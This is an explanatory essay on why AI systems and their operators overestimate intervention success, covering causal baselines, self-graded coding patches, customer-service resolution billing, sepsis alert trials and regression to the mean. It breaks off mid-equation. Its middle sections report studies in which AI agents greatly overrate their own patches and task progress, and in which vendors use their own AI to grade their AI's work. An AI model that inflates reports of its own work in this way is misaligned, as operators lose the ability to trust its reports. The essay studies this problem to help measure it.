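# Why AI systems overestimate the success of their own interventions

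## What it takes to know that an intervention worked

Many AI systems now carry out interventions, which are actions that a system takes or triggers to change an outcome. A hospital model sends an alert so that a nurse reaches a deteriorating patient sooner. A support agent answers a customer, a coding agent submits a patch, and a city's model picks which households get a visit. Afterwards, the system or its operator reports how well the action worked. These reports often overstate the success and sometimes understate it, mostly for reasons that epidemiologists and statisticians already knew from studies of surgery, medicines and job training.

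When Salesforce (2026) announced that it would buy Fin, a customer-service firm formerly known as Intercom, it gave a typical report of success. It listed examples of Fin's AI agents "resolving on average 76% of support volume end-to-end". What would have to be true for that figure to show that the agent helped?

First, the customers' problems must really have gone away. Salesforce did not define "resolving", but Fin's billing rules give an idea of what the word can cover. According to Sher's *Fin AI Agent outcomes*, the company behind Fin counts a resolution, and charges $0.99, when the customer confirms that the answer helped or leaves the conversation without asking for more. A customer who leaves annoyed counts too, unless the software detects the frustration and passes the case to a person. If the customer later reopens the same conversation, the company cancels the charge. A forum user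 pointed out in *Does anyone track whether customers come back on a different channel* (2026) that this correction misses anyone who emails or calls instead.

The other condition, which is easier to overlook, is an estimate of what would have happened without the intervention. Some of those customers would have found the answer on a help page, or got it from a human agent an hour later. Salesforce didn't report how many, so the 76% describes what happened while the AI agent was running but doesn't show what the agent changed.

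In what follows, "the system's assessment" includes a model's own judgement, the dashboards that come with a product, and the operator's analysis of the system's logs. A model's judgement might be a coding agent's report that it has fixed a bug, or a language model's check of the conversations that count as resolved. Zendesk's *About automated resolutions for AI agents* describes such a check as a step in its billing. All three kinds of assessment can go wrong in the same ways, and none requires the system to hold a belief about its own success.

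### Two outcomes, one of them missing

For a single customer with a given problem, let Y(1) be the outcome if the agent answers and Y(0) the outcome if it does not. The effect of the agent's answer on this customer is Y(1) − Y(0). Statisticians call Y(1) and Y(0) potential outcomes. Jerzy Neyman introduced them in 1923 for randomised experiments, and Donald Rubin later extended them to studies without randomisation.

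If an outcome can only be "solved" or "unsolved", there are four kinds of customer. Some will succeed and some will fail whether or not the agent helps, so the agent has no effect on them. Others succeed only with the agent's help, and a few succeed only without it, because the agent would mislead them with a confident wrong answer. When a log shows a solved case, we can't tell from it whether the customer needed the agent, because we never see what would have happened without it. Paul Holland's *Statistics and Causal Inference* (1986) named this the fundamental problem of causal inference. The outcome the same case would have had without the intervention is called the counterfactual.

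To estimate what would have happened without the intervention, we have to specify the alternative. The alternative to an AI answer might be a search page, a human reply after four hours, or no reply at all, and each gives a different Y(0). Almost any competent agent looks excellent compared with no reply, but its effect on the number of problems solved may be close to zero compared with a well-staffed human team. If the agent mainly saves wages, even a large amount, the operator should report wages as the outcome.

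Nobody can recover the counterfactual for one customer, but an average over a group is a more modest target. The quantity that matters most for judging a deployed system is the effect on the treated, the average difference between outcome and counterfactual among the cases that received the intervention:

effect on the treated = E(Y(1) | treated) − E(Y(0) | treated)

Here E stands for an average and the bar means "among". The left-hand average is observable in principle, if somebody checks the outcomes honestly. The other has to be estimated from other data, ideally from a randomly selected comparison group. This effect can also differ from the effect on everybody. An agent that handles only password resets may do them very well, but that is little evidence of how it would do if its operator assigned it billing disputes.

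### Where the error comes from

An operator who reports an effect supplies two numbers. Call the recorded outcome among treated cases m1, and call the figure that stands in for the counterfactual m0, the baseline. The claimed effect is m1 − m0. Subtracting the true effect and regrouping the terms gives

error = (m1 − m0) − (E(Y(1) | treated) − E(Y(0) | treated))

error = (m1 − E(Y(1) | treated)) + (E(Y(0) | treated) − m0)

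This is arithmetic and needs no statistical assumptions. The left-hand part is a scoring error, which is positive when the records make outcomes look better than they were. The right-hand part is a baseline error, which is positive when the baseline is lower than the outcomes these same cases would have had without the intervention. The signs assume that higher outcomes are better, so for deaths or infections we count the patients who avoided them.

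Suppose a support assistant's dashboard shows 80% of cases as resolved, while a careful audit would find 70%. The operator compares the 80% with a 50% resolution rate from an earlier period, but 65% of the customers who got the assistant would have reached a solution without it.

| | Reported | True | Error it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolved with the assistant | 80% | 70% | 10 points |
| Resolved without it | 50% | 65% | 15 points |
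| Effect | 30 points | 5 points | 25 points |

The claimed effect is six times the actual effect, though neither number behind the claim looks absurd. In 1,000 cases, the operator believes that the assistant produced 300 extra solutions, when it produced only 50. At $0.99 for each of the 800 recorded resolutions, each extra solution costs $15.84 rather than the $2.64 the operator would calculate.

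Correcting only half of the error still leaves the claim too high. If the operator audits every transcript and corrects 80% to 70%, the claimed improvement falls only to 20 points, which is still four times the true figure. An audit of outcomes is the more obvious check, so an operator who has done one may think the question is settled.

Errors can also cancel. If the operator had scored the comparison cases by the same lenient rule, and the rule had inflated both success rates by 10 points, it would not have affected the difference between them. A lenient rule distorts the comparison most when the operator applies it to the AI's cases and a stricter rule to the comparison cases.

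People often report a bare success rate as if it were an effect, which sets m0 at zero and so assumes that every one of these cases would otherwise have failed. In the example, that would turn 5 points into 80. Another common and more defensible baseline is the success rate of cases that did not get the intervention. But treated and untreated cases usually differ beforehand, so the simple difference between them mixes a causal effect with a selection bias, as *Bridging Methodologies* (2024) puts it in an exposition of work by the economists Joshua Angrist and Guido Imbens. That selection bias is the same as the baseline error, since it is the gap between what the treated cases would have achieved untreated and what the untreated cases did achieve.

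In 2025, Commonwealth Bank of Australia had trouble with a baseline when it measured the effect of a new voice bot. In July the bank announced that the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week and that it no longer needed 45 customer-service jobs, according to ITPro's *Australia's biggest bank cut staff for AI, then it backtracked*. The Finance Sector Union, which represents the staff, disagreed. Its article *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong* said that calls were rising, that the bank was offering overtime and putting team leaders on the phones, and that management would not share its call figures. Within weeks the bank withdrew the cuts. A spokesperson conceded that the initial assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations", according to Digital Nation's *CBA to keep roles it had reviewed after installing AI bot*.

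Calls may have risen by less than they would have without the bot, so the increase does not show that the bot had no effect. Neither side published an estimate of how many calls there would have been without it. The staffing decision, however, depended on how many calls would arrive, so even a correct estimate of the bot's effect would not have shown that those 45 people were redundant. According to the union, management admitted that it had not properly considered that the increase would last for months.

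### Done, predicted, or caused

People who discuss a system's success often conflate three questions: whether the task got done, whether the prediction was accurate, and whether the outcome improved because of the system. Task completion concerns only Y(1). The accuracy of a risk model, tested on records from before its launch, concerns only Y(0), since it measures whether the people the model flags go on to have the bad outcome when nobody intervenes. Only the third question concerns the difference between Y(1) and Y(0).

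Business reporting often relies on completion figures, such as the one in the headline of Tutova (2026), *Zendesk CEO says AI is already doing up to 90% of its customer service*. Service could have improved, worsened or stayed the same with AI doing that share of the work. Mistaking accuracy for benefit is harder to notice, because accuracy is a real scientific achievement and researchers measure it carefully.

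Schuler, Bhardwaj and Liu (2020), in *Performance metrics for intervention-triggering prediction models do not reflect an expected reduction*, worked out what accuracy does and does not tell a hospital. Their setting is a model that fires an alert when a patient's risk passes a threshold, so that staff can step in. Researchers usually test such a model on old records and count the true positives, the patients whom it would have flagged and who did deteriorate. That count is a ceiling. An alert cannot prevent a deterioration that it did not foresee, and it will not prevent all of those it did. If the intervention multiplies every patient's risk by the same ratio ρ, the expected number of prevented outcomes is

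prevented outcomes = (1 − ρ) × true positives

If the intervention prevents the same fraction ρ of bad outcomes among each model's true positives, accuracy ranks the models correctly, even if nobody knows ρ. For example, if ρ is one half, the intervention prevents 50 bad outcomes with a model that has 100 true positives and 40 with a model that has 80. But old records predate the intervention, so they can't show whether ρ is the same for each model.

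Two models can be equally accurate by any metric that counts only hits and misses, yet differ greatly in how many bad outcomes they help prevent. Schuler and colleagues imagine two models that each have 100 true positives and 100 missed cases, a sensitivity of 50%. The first finds patients who are too ill to respond to treatment, and the second finds patients who would respond. If treatment saves half of the responders and none of the rest, treating the patients found by the second model prevents 50 bad outcomes, while treating those found by the first prevents none.

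Timing makes this worse, as a simulation in the same paper illustrates. The "patients" are points that a steady force and random gusts push along a line, the bad outcome is crossing a mark on the right, and the intervention is one hard shove to the left, which comes too late if the point has already gathered speed. The researchers fitted a risk model, tested it on simulated old records, and then ran a simulated randomised trial. When they raised the alert threshold from 20% to 40% risk, the share of first alerts that were true positives went up slightly, from 77% to 80%. The number of outcomes prevented per alert in the trial fell from about 0.67 to 0.15. A plausible reason is that a stricter threshold waits for surer cases, and surer cases are later ones. (The ratios are safer to use than the raw counts here, because the paper describes 500 test patients and then tabulates 908 first alerts.)

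When a system scores patients every hour, even the number of successes depends on how they are counted. Schuler and colleagues compared three counting methods from the literature, using real hospital records and the Advanced Alert Monitor, a model that estimates the risk that an inpatient will deteriorate within 12 hours. At a 1% threshold, treating every patient-hour as a separate prediction gave 87,320 true positives. Using only the score four hours after admission gave 2,583. Counting each patient's first alert, and any deterioration after it, gave 14,626. The largest count was about 34 times the smallest, although the model and patients were the same. They recommend the first-alert count because it at least estimates something useful to a hospital, the maximum number of deteriorations that the alerts could prevent if staff ignored every alert after the first.

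They also conclude that nobody can evaluate an alert thoroughly from records in which the intervention never took place. If the records do include it, an analyst can try to estimate the value of a new policy, which is a rule for which action to take in which case. This requires that the propensities, each case's probabilities of receiving each action, are known or can be estimated.

### The error can be negative

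The same calculation can make a good intervention look harmful, so the arithmetic alone doesn't explain a tendency to overestimate. An explanation has to identify something about how a particular operator scored the outcomes or chose the baseline.

*A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), a textbook by Peng Ding, uses kidney-stone data from 1986 to compare open surgery with a less invasive puncture procedure. Surgery succeeded more often both among patients with small stones (93% against 87%) and among patients with large ones (73% against 69%). Overall, though, surgery succeeded in 273 of 350 patients (78.0%) and the puncture procedure in 289 of 350 (82.6%), so anyone who compared only these totals would report that surgery lowered the success rate by 4.6 points. Surgery's overall rate was lower because large stones are harder to treat by either method, and 77% of the patients who had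 them got surgery, compared with 24% of the patients with small stones.

Applying the puncture procedure's success rates to the surgical group's mix of stones gives a counterfactual success rate of about 73.2%. If stone size is the only relevant difference between the groups, the effect on the treated is a gain of 4.8 points, and the baseline was 9.4 points too high. This calculation involves no scoring error, so the whole mistake in the error identity comes from the comparison.

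Adjustment made a larger difference in Ding's reanalysis of data on an American job-training programme. Before adjustment, trainees earned about $8,500 a year less than the comparison group. After adjustment for recorded differences such as earlier earnings, the estimate became a gain of about $1,070, with a standard error of $554, so some doubt remains about whether the programme raised earnings.

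## Recording the outcome when the system grades its own work

Coding tasks isolate scoring error from baseline error. A bug that nobody patches stays unfixed, so the baseline is zero and any exaggeration must come from misjudging the finished patch.

### Agents that judge their own patches

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, used 100 random tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a collection of software problems that typically require changes to several files. GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 each wrote patches, and tests hidden from the agents determined which patches worked. A second agent, which ran on the same model and had read-only access to the code, estimated the probability of success.

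The agent made one estimate before starting work, based on the task description and the existing code, and others when the work was a quarter, half and three quarters done. It then reviewed the finished patch under two prompts. Under the standard prompt it estimated how likely the patch was to be correct, and under the other it was told to look for bugs before answering.

| Model | Patches that worked | Average estimate before | Average estimate after | After looking for bugs |
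|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 47% |

An operator who relied on the standard review would overstate GPT's success rate by 38 percentage points and Gemini's by 55. The estimates fell during the work. Claude's fell from 58% at the first checkpoint to 17% at the last, which was below its true success rate. But the estimates fell about as much for patches that worked as for patches that failed, so the drop was little use as a warning of failure.

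The finished-patch estimates also did little to distinguish working patches from failed ones. In random pairs of one working and one failed patch, GPT's standard review gave the working patch the higher estimate 58% of the time, compared with 55% for Claude, 51% for Gemini and 50% for guessing. Each model had so few successes that the results for GPT and Claude are statistically compatible with guessing.

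Most of the serious mistakes were overestimates. Across all models and methods, 62% of the estimates for failed patches were at least 70%, while only 11% of the estimates for working patches were below 30%. We should expect most of this asymmetry when estimates are high on average and barely depend on whether the patch worked.

About 72 in 100 patches failed, averaged over the three models. Under the standard review, 72% of those failures received an estimate of 70% or more, so an operator who accepts every patch with such an estimate would accept about 52 broken patches per 100 tasks. Asking the reviewer to look for bugs reduced the share to 45%, or about 32 broken patches, and raised the cost of a review from $0.23 to $0.52.

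One failed patch shows how looking for bugs can help. The patch, for the OpenLibrary website, added a missing identifier to a list of fields that the site's search should fetch. The standard reviewer found this plausible and gave the patch an 85% chance of success. The reviewer that was looking for bugs noticed that a later function would drop the field from the output, and gave the patch a 25% chance.

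The lower averages don't prove that this kind of discovery was common, because a prompt that lowers every estimate equally also brings the average closer to the truth when most patches fail. That seems to have happened with GPT, whose estimates fell by 12 points for failed patches and 11 for working ones. Gemini's fell by 18 and 5 points, and Claude's by 16 and 8. The larger drops for failed patches suggest that the prompt helped these two models find faults, but neither model's difference was statistically significant.

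Kaddour and colleagues tested whether the models simply prefer their own work by having GPT and Gemini review each other's patches on a smaller sample of 25. GPT gave its own patches 74% on average and Gemini's 51%, while Gemini gave its own 72% and GPT's 91%. Both models favoured GPT's patches, which had worked more often in the main experiment. All four averages were too high, so self-preference can't be the main explanation. The way a conversation presents an action may still matter, since Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) found in *Self-Attribution Bias* that models tend to rate the same action more favourably when it appears as their own.

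Asking three models for their opinions did not solve the problem either. Before the work began, their estimates all fell on the same side of 50% for 87% of tasks, but they were right in only 13% of those cases. When the prompt asked them to look for problems, they agreed on 44% of tasks and were right in 38% of those.

### Whether newer models still do it

The three models date from around the end of 2025, and later ones are considerably more capable. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) mainly studied how well agents manage their time, but it also asked them to score their own work. The agents had to rebuild a program given only its compiled version and documentation, and their true score was the share of hidden tests that the new program passed. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overrated their work by 20 points on average. In a follow-up, GPT-5.6 Sol also consistently scored itself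 too high, giving scores in the mid-90s to several runs that had passed fewer than 50% of the tests.

Claude Opus 5 usually underrated itself, typically by more than 10 points. This is a real exception, but Opus 5 passed 96.8% of the tests on average, which left almost no room to overestimate. A model that always gave itself 86% would underrate itself on these tasks and badly overrate itself on harder ones. There is a hint of this in a run where Opus 5 and Sol both tried to rebuild the PHP interpreter. Both guessed about 70%, but the true scores were 7% and 14.5%.

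Models' forecasts of their own success show a similar bias. In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) asked three models how likely they were to complete tasks in a computer's command line. GLM-5.2, a large model, was too optimistic by 13 points on one set of tasks and 15 on a harder one. Qwen3.5-9B, which is small enough to run on a consumer device, was too optimistic by 38 and 41 points. After attempting one task 32 times, it judged 31 of the attempts successful, though only one had worked.

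In physical tasks, an agent has the added difficulty of noticing what its last action did. *EmbodiedMonitor* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight recent models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, on 100 tasks in simulated homes and other indoor spaces. The simulator sometimes made an action fail or undid an earlier step, for example by making the agent drop what it was holding. Late in the tasks, the models overstated their progress by 10.6 to 22.0 points. At the end, their estimates of how much they had completed were more accurate than their first forecasts but still generally too high. One model that was supposed to wash its face and eat some bread ate an eggplant and reported with 96% confidence that it had made progress.

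The bias persists in newer models than the ones Kaddour and colleagues tested, though it seems smaller in stronger models and in one case was reversed. The models in these studies estimated different things, from the chance of complete success to the share of tests passed, so the figures can't be put on one trend line. The studies also had a known right answer for every task, which most operators lack. If operators ask an agent how much time it saved, it also has to guess how long the work would have taken without it.

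### Silence counted as success

Customer service has no hidden test to check whether the AI solved the problem, and many customers stop replying, so vendors must decide how to count those conversations. SparrowDesk, a small vendor, counts a conversation as an assumed resolution and bills for it if "the customer leaves without replying" to the AI's last message and nothing more happens for 24 hours. Fin uses the same term for its silent customers.

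Suppose an AI agent handles 1,000 conversations. In 240, the customer writes something like "that helped", in 560 the customer stops replying, and in the other 200 the customer asks for a human. The dashboard counts the silent customers as resolved, so it shows a resolution rate of 80%. If we accept every confirmation as genuine and count the 200 requests for a human as failures, the true rate could be anywhere from 24% to 80%, depending on how many of the silent customers got what they needed.

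| Silent customers whose problem was solved | True resolution rate | Scoring error |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 74.4% | 5.6 points |
| 80% | 68.8% | 11.2 points |
| 50% | 52.0% | 28.0 points |
| 20% | 35.2% | 44.8 points |

The scoring error is the share of conversations in which the customer went silent, multiplied by the share of those customers whose problem wasn't solved. Even if four in five silent customers had their problem solved, the success rate on the dashboard would be 11 points too high. Without more information, the true rate could be anywhere from 24% to 80%.

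The rule can also make a worse service look better. If the operator hides the button for reaching a human, and 100 of the 200 customers who would have pressed it give up instead, the resolution rate rises from 80% to 90%, although the AI has solved no more problems. If the vendor charges per resolution, the operator also pays for those 100 customers.

Some vendors also review the conversation after waiting for a follow-up. At Zendesk, a language model reads it once 72 hours have passed without one. If the model judges that the AI met the request, the company counts a "verified" resolution, and otherwise a "contained" one. This should catch conversations in which the AI obviously failed to help, but the model sees only the text. Zendesk's own marketing, aimed at its rivals, gives an example where that isn't enough. A customer asks about a refund, the AI replies that refunds take five to seven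 business days, and the conversation ends. Confirming that the refund arrived would require checking the payment records.

Using an AI to check an AI also brings back the problem of self-grading. Fin acknowledges in a marketing page, *Resolution Rate vs. Deflection Rate*, that most vendors use their own AI to grade their own work, and that this creates a conflict of interest when billing depends on the grade. Its proposed improvement includes a quality score that is also automated and made by Fin. The reporting template from Intercom, Fin's former name, is more useful because it lists confirmed and assumed resolution rates separately, so an operator can see how much of the headline rate comes from customers who stopped replying.

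### Better checklists, same number of deaths

A proxy outcome is a measure used in place of the result that matters because it is easier to record. Even an accurate record of a proxy can mislead. For example, guidelines for treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, set out a "bundle" of steps that hospital staff should complete within a few hours, such as taking blood cultures, measuring lactate and giving antibiotics. Software can track these steps easily, and hospitals hope that completing them saves lives.

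From December 2020 to November 2021, one trial at a specialist referral hospital enrolled 3,269 patients whose clinicians thought sepsis likely. Software checked for missing steps and generated a reminder page when a deadline was less than an hour away. Every seven days, the researchers switched between sending the pages and withholding them. The comparison group therefore came from the same hospital and period, which made the baseline reasonably sound.

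The analysis covered the 1,377 patients for whom the software generated a page, 670 in weeks when it sent the pages and 707 in weeks when it withheld them. Clinicians ordered every step on time for 29.6% of the first group and 21.1% of the second, a gain of 8.5 points. The gain in care that patients actually received on time was smaller, at 5.6 points (22.7% against 17.1%). Mortality was 8.4% with the pages and 8.3% without.

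The pages may still have saved some patients. A rough 95% confidence interval for the difference in mortality runs from 2.8 percentage points lower with the pages to 3.0 points higher. A trial of this size would have an 80% chance of detecting a benefit only if mortality fell from 8.3% to about 4.6%. Few changes in hospital care nearly halve mortality, and a reminder that changed treatment for about one patient in 18 was very unlikely to do so.

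The investigators knew that mortality would be hard to study. Their *Statistical Analysis Plan* (2021) estimated that they would need 6,168 patients. A trial would need 514 patients to detect a fall in mortality from 20% to 12% if every page changed the patient's treatment. The investigators assumed that only a third of enrolled patients would trigger a page and that only a quarter of pages would change treatment, which multiplied the number by 12.

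Even that was probably too few patients. Nobody can identify the patients whose treatment a page changed, so the comparison has to include everyone who triggered a page. An 8-point benefit for a quarter of them averages 2 points across the whole group, and a conventional test would need about 12,000 such patients to detect a fall from 20% to 18%.

How large a benefit should we have expected? Milano, Desai and colleagues (2018), in *Sepsis Bundle Adherence Is Associated with Improved Survival in Severe Sepsis*, found mortality of 17.9% among patients who received the full bundle and 20.4% among those who did not, in records of 4,582 patients. These were not randomised groups, so the bundle may not have caused the difference. If it did, and if the pages worked only by getting the bundle completed, then

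change in mortality = change in adherence × effect of adherence on mortality

or 0.056 × 2.5 points, which is 0.14 points. That is about 1.4 deaths avoided per 1,000 patients. A trial would need roughly 600,000 patients in each group to detect it reliably. The improvement in the proxy is about 40 times as large as the improvement in survival that it might plausibly bring, which helps explain why people prefer to study the proxy.

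The second trial used a language model. Boussina, Allison and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Record Abstraction for Quality Improvement in Sepsis Care Using Artificial Intelligence*, randomised 66 emergency physicians at two hospitals in San Diego. When a sepsis patient left the hospital, the model checked the record against SEP-1, the US government's sepsis bundle. Physicians in the intervention group got an email about the case, and sometimes a phone call if they had missed a step. Physicians in the control group got feedback only on cases that the hospital sampled for its official reports, usually three to four months later.

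Care met the standard for 82.9% of patients in the intervention group and 70.1% in the control group. Within 30 days, 25 of 180 patients in the intervention group (13.9%) had died, compared with 13 of 121 in the control group (10.7%). The odds ratio for death was 1.34, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 2.77, so the data are consistent with a substantial benefit, a substantial harm or no effect. The researchers had chosen the sample size to detect a 15-point rise in compliance with the standard. Mortality would have had to drop from 10.7% to roughly 2% for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting the change.

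It is also unclear how much patients' treatment changed. Most of the gain came from one step, a large dose of intravenous fluid, which physicians missed for 13.2% of control patients and 1.7% of patients in the intervention group. But a physician can satisfy this step by giving the fluid or by documenting a good reason to give less, such as heart failure. Among patients for whom the trial reported fluid volumes, 74.0% in the intervention group and 66.7% in the control group received the full dose, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Boussina and colleagues acknowledge that better documentation may account for some of the improvement.

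A proxy result can become vaguer as others repeat it. Clinical Trials Arena reported that 82.9% of physicians in the AI group achieved compliance, but the figure was a share of patients. The article also quoted an executive of Clariyon, the company behind the tool, as saying that the tool "actively drives proactive clinical interventions". In the trial, though, the feedback came at discharge, too late to affect the care of the patient it described.

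Neither trial is good evidence that sepsis software fails to save lives. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* pooled earlier studies and found that electronic alerts were associated with a 22% lower risk of death. A reduction of that size in the paging trial would lower mortality from 8.3% to about 6.5%, which is well within the range the trial could not rule out. However, Boussina and colleagues cite a more recent review that found no moderate- or high-quality evidence linking SEP-1 compliance to better survival. If a hospital reports only its higher compliance rate, readers won't learn of this disagreement.

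### Getting a trustworthy score

For code, the best remedy is a test that the agent can't read or change. An operator can write one for each reported bug before the agent starts, keep it outside the agent's workspace and run it on the finished patch. A patch can pass and still be slow, insecure or hard to maintain, but the agent's opinion of its own work doesn't affect the test result.

When grading requires judgement, the graders should be outsiders who don't know which cases had the intervention. Suppose the true success rate is 60% both with and without an AI system. If graders mistakenly pass 10% of the failures in the comparison group but 30% of the failures in the AI group, they will record success rates of 64% and 72%, and the system will appear to add 8 percentage points even though it has no effect.

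The San Diego trial left room for this kind of bias. Three members of the study team made the final decisions on compliance while reviewing the language model's verdicts. One of the three also made the feedback calls, so he knew which group at least some of the physicians were in. The paper describes the trial as single-blind but does not say whether the graders were the ones blinded. None of this affects the death counts, which require little judgement from a grader.

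To blind graders properly, an operator has to remove the system's own verdict as well as the group labels, and mix the two sets of cases together. The AI's writing style may still reveal a case's source. The operator can check for this by asking the graders to guess the source of each case. If they guess no better than chance, the blinding probably worked.

Silent cases need follow-up, but even a modest random sample can greatly narrow the range of possible resolution rates. The operator in the earlier example might pick 200 of the 560 silent customers and check by phone, or in order and payment records, whether the problem went away. If staff learn the outcome for 150 of them and 105 were solved, the share of the sample that was solved is between 52.5% (if all 50 unknown cases were failures) and 77.5% (if all were successes). The overall resolution rate is then between about 53% and 67%,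 give or take a few points of sampling error, compared with the original range of 24% to 80%. The whole new range is below the dashboard's figure. The sample has to be random because outcomes known only for cases that somebody chose to review (a form of selective labels) may not represent the rest.

An operator can also use known outcomes to correct the system's estimates. A common method, Platt scaling, fits a curve that converts each raw estimate into the rate at which tasks with similar estimates have succeeded. For GPT-5.2-Codex, Kaddour and colleagues found that this reduced the average gap between estimated and actual success rates to 1 point, compared with 30 points for the prompt that asked for bugs. Yang and colleagues tested a similar correction on tasks they had not used to fit it, and it reduced the gap for all eight models and every type of report.

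Recalibration can fix the average without making the individual estimates any more informative. If 35% of patches work, a reviewer that gives every patch a 35% chance of working is perfectly calibrated but can't tell good patches from bad ones. Gemini 3.8 Flash came close to this in the simulated homes. When it judged whether its last action had made progress, its corrected confidence levels all fell into the same narrow band, and the remaining calibration error was only 0.03%.

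A correction may also stop working when the tasks change. When Suvarna and colleagues moved from easier to harder command-line tasks, all three models lowered their forecasts, but by less than their success rates fell. A correction curve fitted to the easier tasks would therefore have left the forecasts for the harder ones too high. An operator that gives its system harder work has to check a new sample of outcomes.

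## Before-and-after comparisons and regression to the mean

An operator with accurate outcome records still needs a baseline, and the most common one is the same cases before the system acted. For example, an insurer compares its members' costs in the year before they joined a programme with their costs in the year after, and reports the drop as a saving. The data are already on file, and each member seems to serve as their own control.

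A before-and-after comparison assumes that nothing would have changed without the intervention. This assumption is especially poor for systems that select cases at their worst. Risk models flag patients after a run of hospital stays, and monitoring agents restart servers when response times spike. Many of these cases would have improved anyway. *Digital health tools and point solutions* (Langer, Shaw and Glover, 2026) describes a vendor whose heart-disease programme enrols people who had a heart attack in the previous year. Their costs fall mainly because the emergency and the operation are over, but the vendor counts the whole fall as a saving.

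### Why extreme cases improve on their own

Let Y1 be a patient's number of hospital admissions in one year and Y2 the number in the next. If nobody intervenes, the expected number in the second year for patients who had y admissions in the first is

E(Y2 | Y1 = y) = mean + r(y − mean)

where r is the correlation between the two years. The formula assumes that the mean and the spread stay the same from year to year and that a straight line describes the relationship between the years, as it does when the two counts are jointly normal. When r is between 0 and 1, patients with an extreme first year will on average be closer to the mean in the second. This is regression to the mean.

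Suppose patients average 2 admissions a year, the correlation between one year's admissions and the next's is 0.5, and a system selects patients who had 6. The next year, those patients will average 2 + 0.5 × (6 − 2) = 4 admissions without any help, a fall of a third. If the operator enrols 500 of them in a programme that has no effect, its report will show 1,000 admissions avoided. Even a harmful programme that caused one extra admission for every two patients would appear to work, because they would average 4.5 admissions, 25% fewer than the year before.

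This happens because a year's count reflects both lasting problems, such as heart failure, and temporary ones, such as a broken hip. Patients with 6 admissions have usually had more temporary problems than average. If the temporary parts of the two years' counts are unrelated, r is the share of the variation between patients that comes from lasting problems. With r at 0.5, these patients will average 2 excess admissions the next year, down from 4.

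The effect can be very large in real data. *Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives* (Linden, 2013) followed chronically ill members of a health plan for two years in which no programme for their diseases was running. Depending on the disease, the most expensive fifth cost an average of $20,000 to $27,000 in the first year and $7,000 to $10,000 in the second. The cheapest fifth went from under $300 to between $4,700 and $8,000. A programme for the most expensive fifth would have appeared to cut costs by at least half, and one for the cheapest fifth would have appeared to raise them more than fifteenfold.

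Calculating the expected regression and subtracting it from the observed improvement is risky when the data don't fit the formula's assumptions. Linden tried it on 118 people who had served as controls in a study of health coaching. The 34 with the worst physical health scores improved by 8.3 points in three months without any coaching, whereas the standard formula predicted 3.4. Linden attributes the underestimate to the skewed scores, but something else probably contributed to the improvement too. The other 84 people stayed about the same, so the average for the whole group must have risen by about 2.4 points, and regression to the mean doesn't raise the overall average.

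### How the selection rule changes the false gain

The false gain in the formula is (1 − r)(y − mean), so it grows as the selected cases get further from the mean. If the system had picked patients with 10 admissions, they would have averaged 6 the next year, a fall of 40%.

The false gain also grows when the selection score gives more weight to recent events. Linden simulated patients with average annual costs of $5,000 and a standard deviation of $1,350, and selected the most expensive fifth. The table shows the results of his formulas for three ways of choosing that fifth, assuming a correlation of 0.5 between any two years.

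| Patients ranked by | Average cost before | Average cost next year, without help | False saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last year's cost | $6,890 | $5,945 | $945 |
| Average of the last two years | $6,637 | $6,091 | $546 |
| Average of the last four years | $6,494 | $6,195 | $299 |

Ranking patients by last year's cost produces a false saving more than three times as large as ranking them by their four-year average. The patients it selects would also cost less in the coming year, so there is less to save. An operator who chose between these rules by their reported savings would pick the one worst at finding expensive patients.

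Patients can get steadily sicker, so a risk model may predict better if it gives recent events more weight. But last year's cost still isn't a fair baseline for measuring an intervention's effect.

### The Camden trial

The Camden Coalition in New Jersey ran a nationally known programme for people with very frequent hospital stays. It used daily hospital data to find them and sent nurses, social workers and community health workers to help them after they went home. The programme selected people at a high point in their use of care, as many AI systems do, though it was not an AI system itself. Until the results of a randomised trial appeared in 2020, the only published evidence of its effect was a before-and-after analysis of 36 patients' spending and a matched comparison that included 149 programme patients.

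Finkelstein, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Health Care Hotspotting*, randomly assigned 800 hospital patients to the programme or to usual care. All had at least two chronic conditions and at least one other hospital stay in the previous six months. Patients in the programme averaged 7.6 home visits and 8.8 phone calls. Within 180 days of discharge, 62.3% of the programme group and 61.7% of the control group were readmitted. After adjustment, the programme group's rate was 0.8 percentage points higher, with a 95% confidence interval from 6.0 points lower to 7.6 points higher.

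To qualify, patients in both groups needed a hospital admission in the six months before enrolment, so the share with an admission started at 100% and was almost certain to fall. In the six months after enrolment, it fell to about 62% in the programme group and 61.7% in the control group. An analyst who had data on only the programme group would have reported its 38-point fall as a success.

The result also depended on which earlier period the analyst chose. The share of programme patients with an admission was 29 percentage points higher after enrolment than in the period from 12 to 18 months before it, so an analyst could use the same patients to argue either that the programme prevented admissions or that it caused them. The result depended on the measure too. The average number of admissions fell by much less than the headline share, from 1.72 to 1.52 in the programme group and from 1.78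 to 1.54 in the control group.

The trial doesn't rule out a modest benefit. *Hospital Readmissions by Variation in Engagement in the Health Care Hotspotting Trial* (Yang, Wiest and colleagues, 2023), a reanalysis partly by Coalition staff, found that greater participation was associated with lower readmission rates after 30 and 90 days. The programme may have helped the patients who engaged with it most, but the 38-point drop is not evidence that it did, because the control group had an equally large drop.

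### Trends, seasons and coincidences

Before-and-after comparisons can also mislead when nobody selects extreme cases. Suppose a support team keeps improving its help pages, so the share of problems solved rises by one percentage point every month. If the team adds an AI agent after a year, the average for the following year will be 12 points higher than for the year before, even if the agent contributes nothing.

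An interrupted time series deals with this by estimating the trend before the launch and extending it past the launch date. Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini (2016), in *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions*, explain the method, and their 2020 corrigendum gives the basic equation as

Y = β0 + β1T + β2X + β3(T − T0)X

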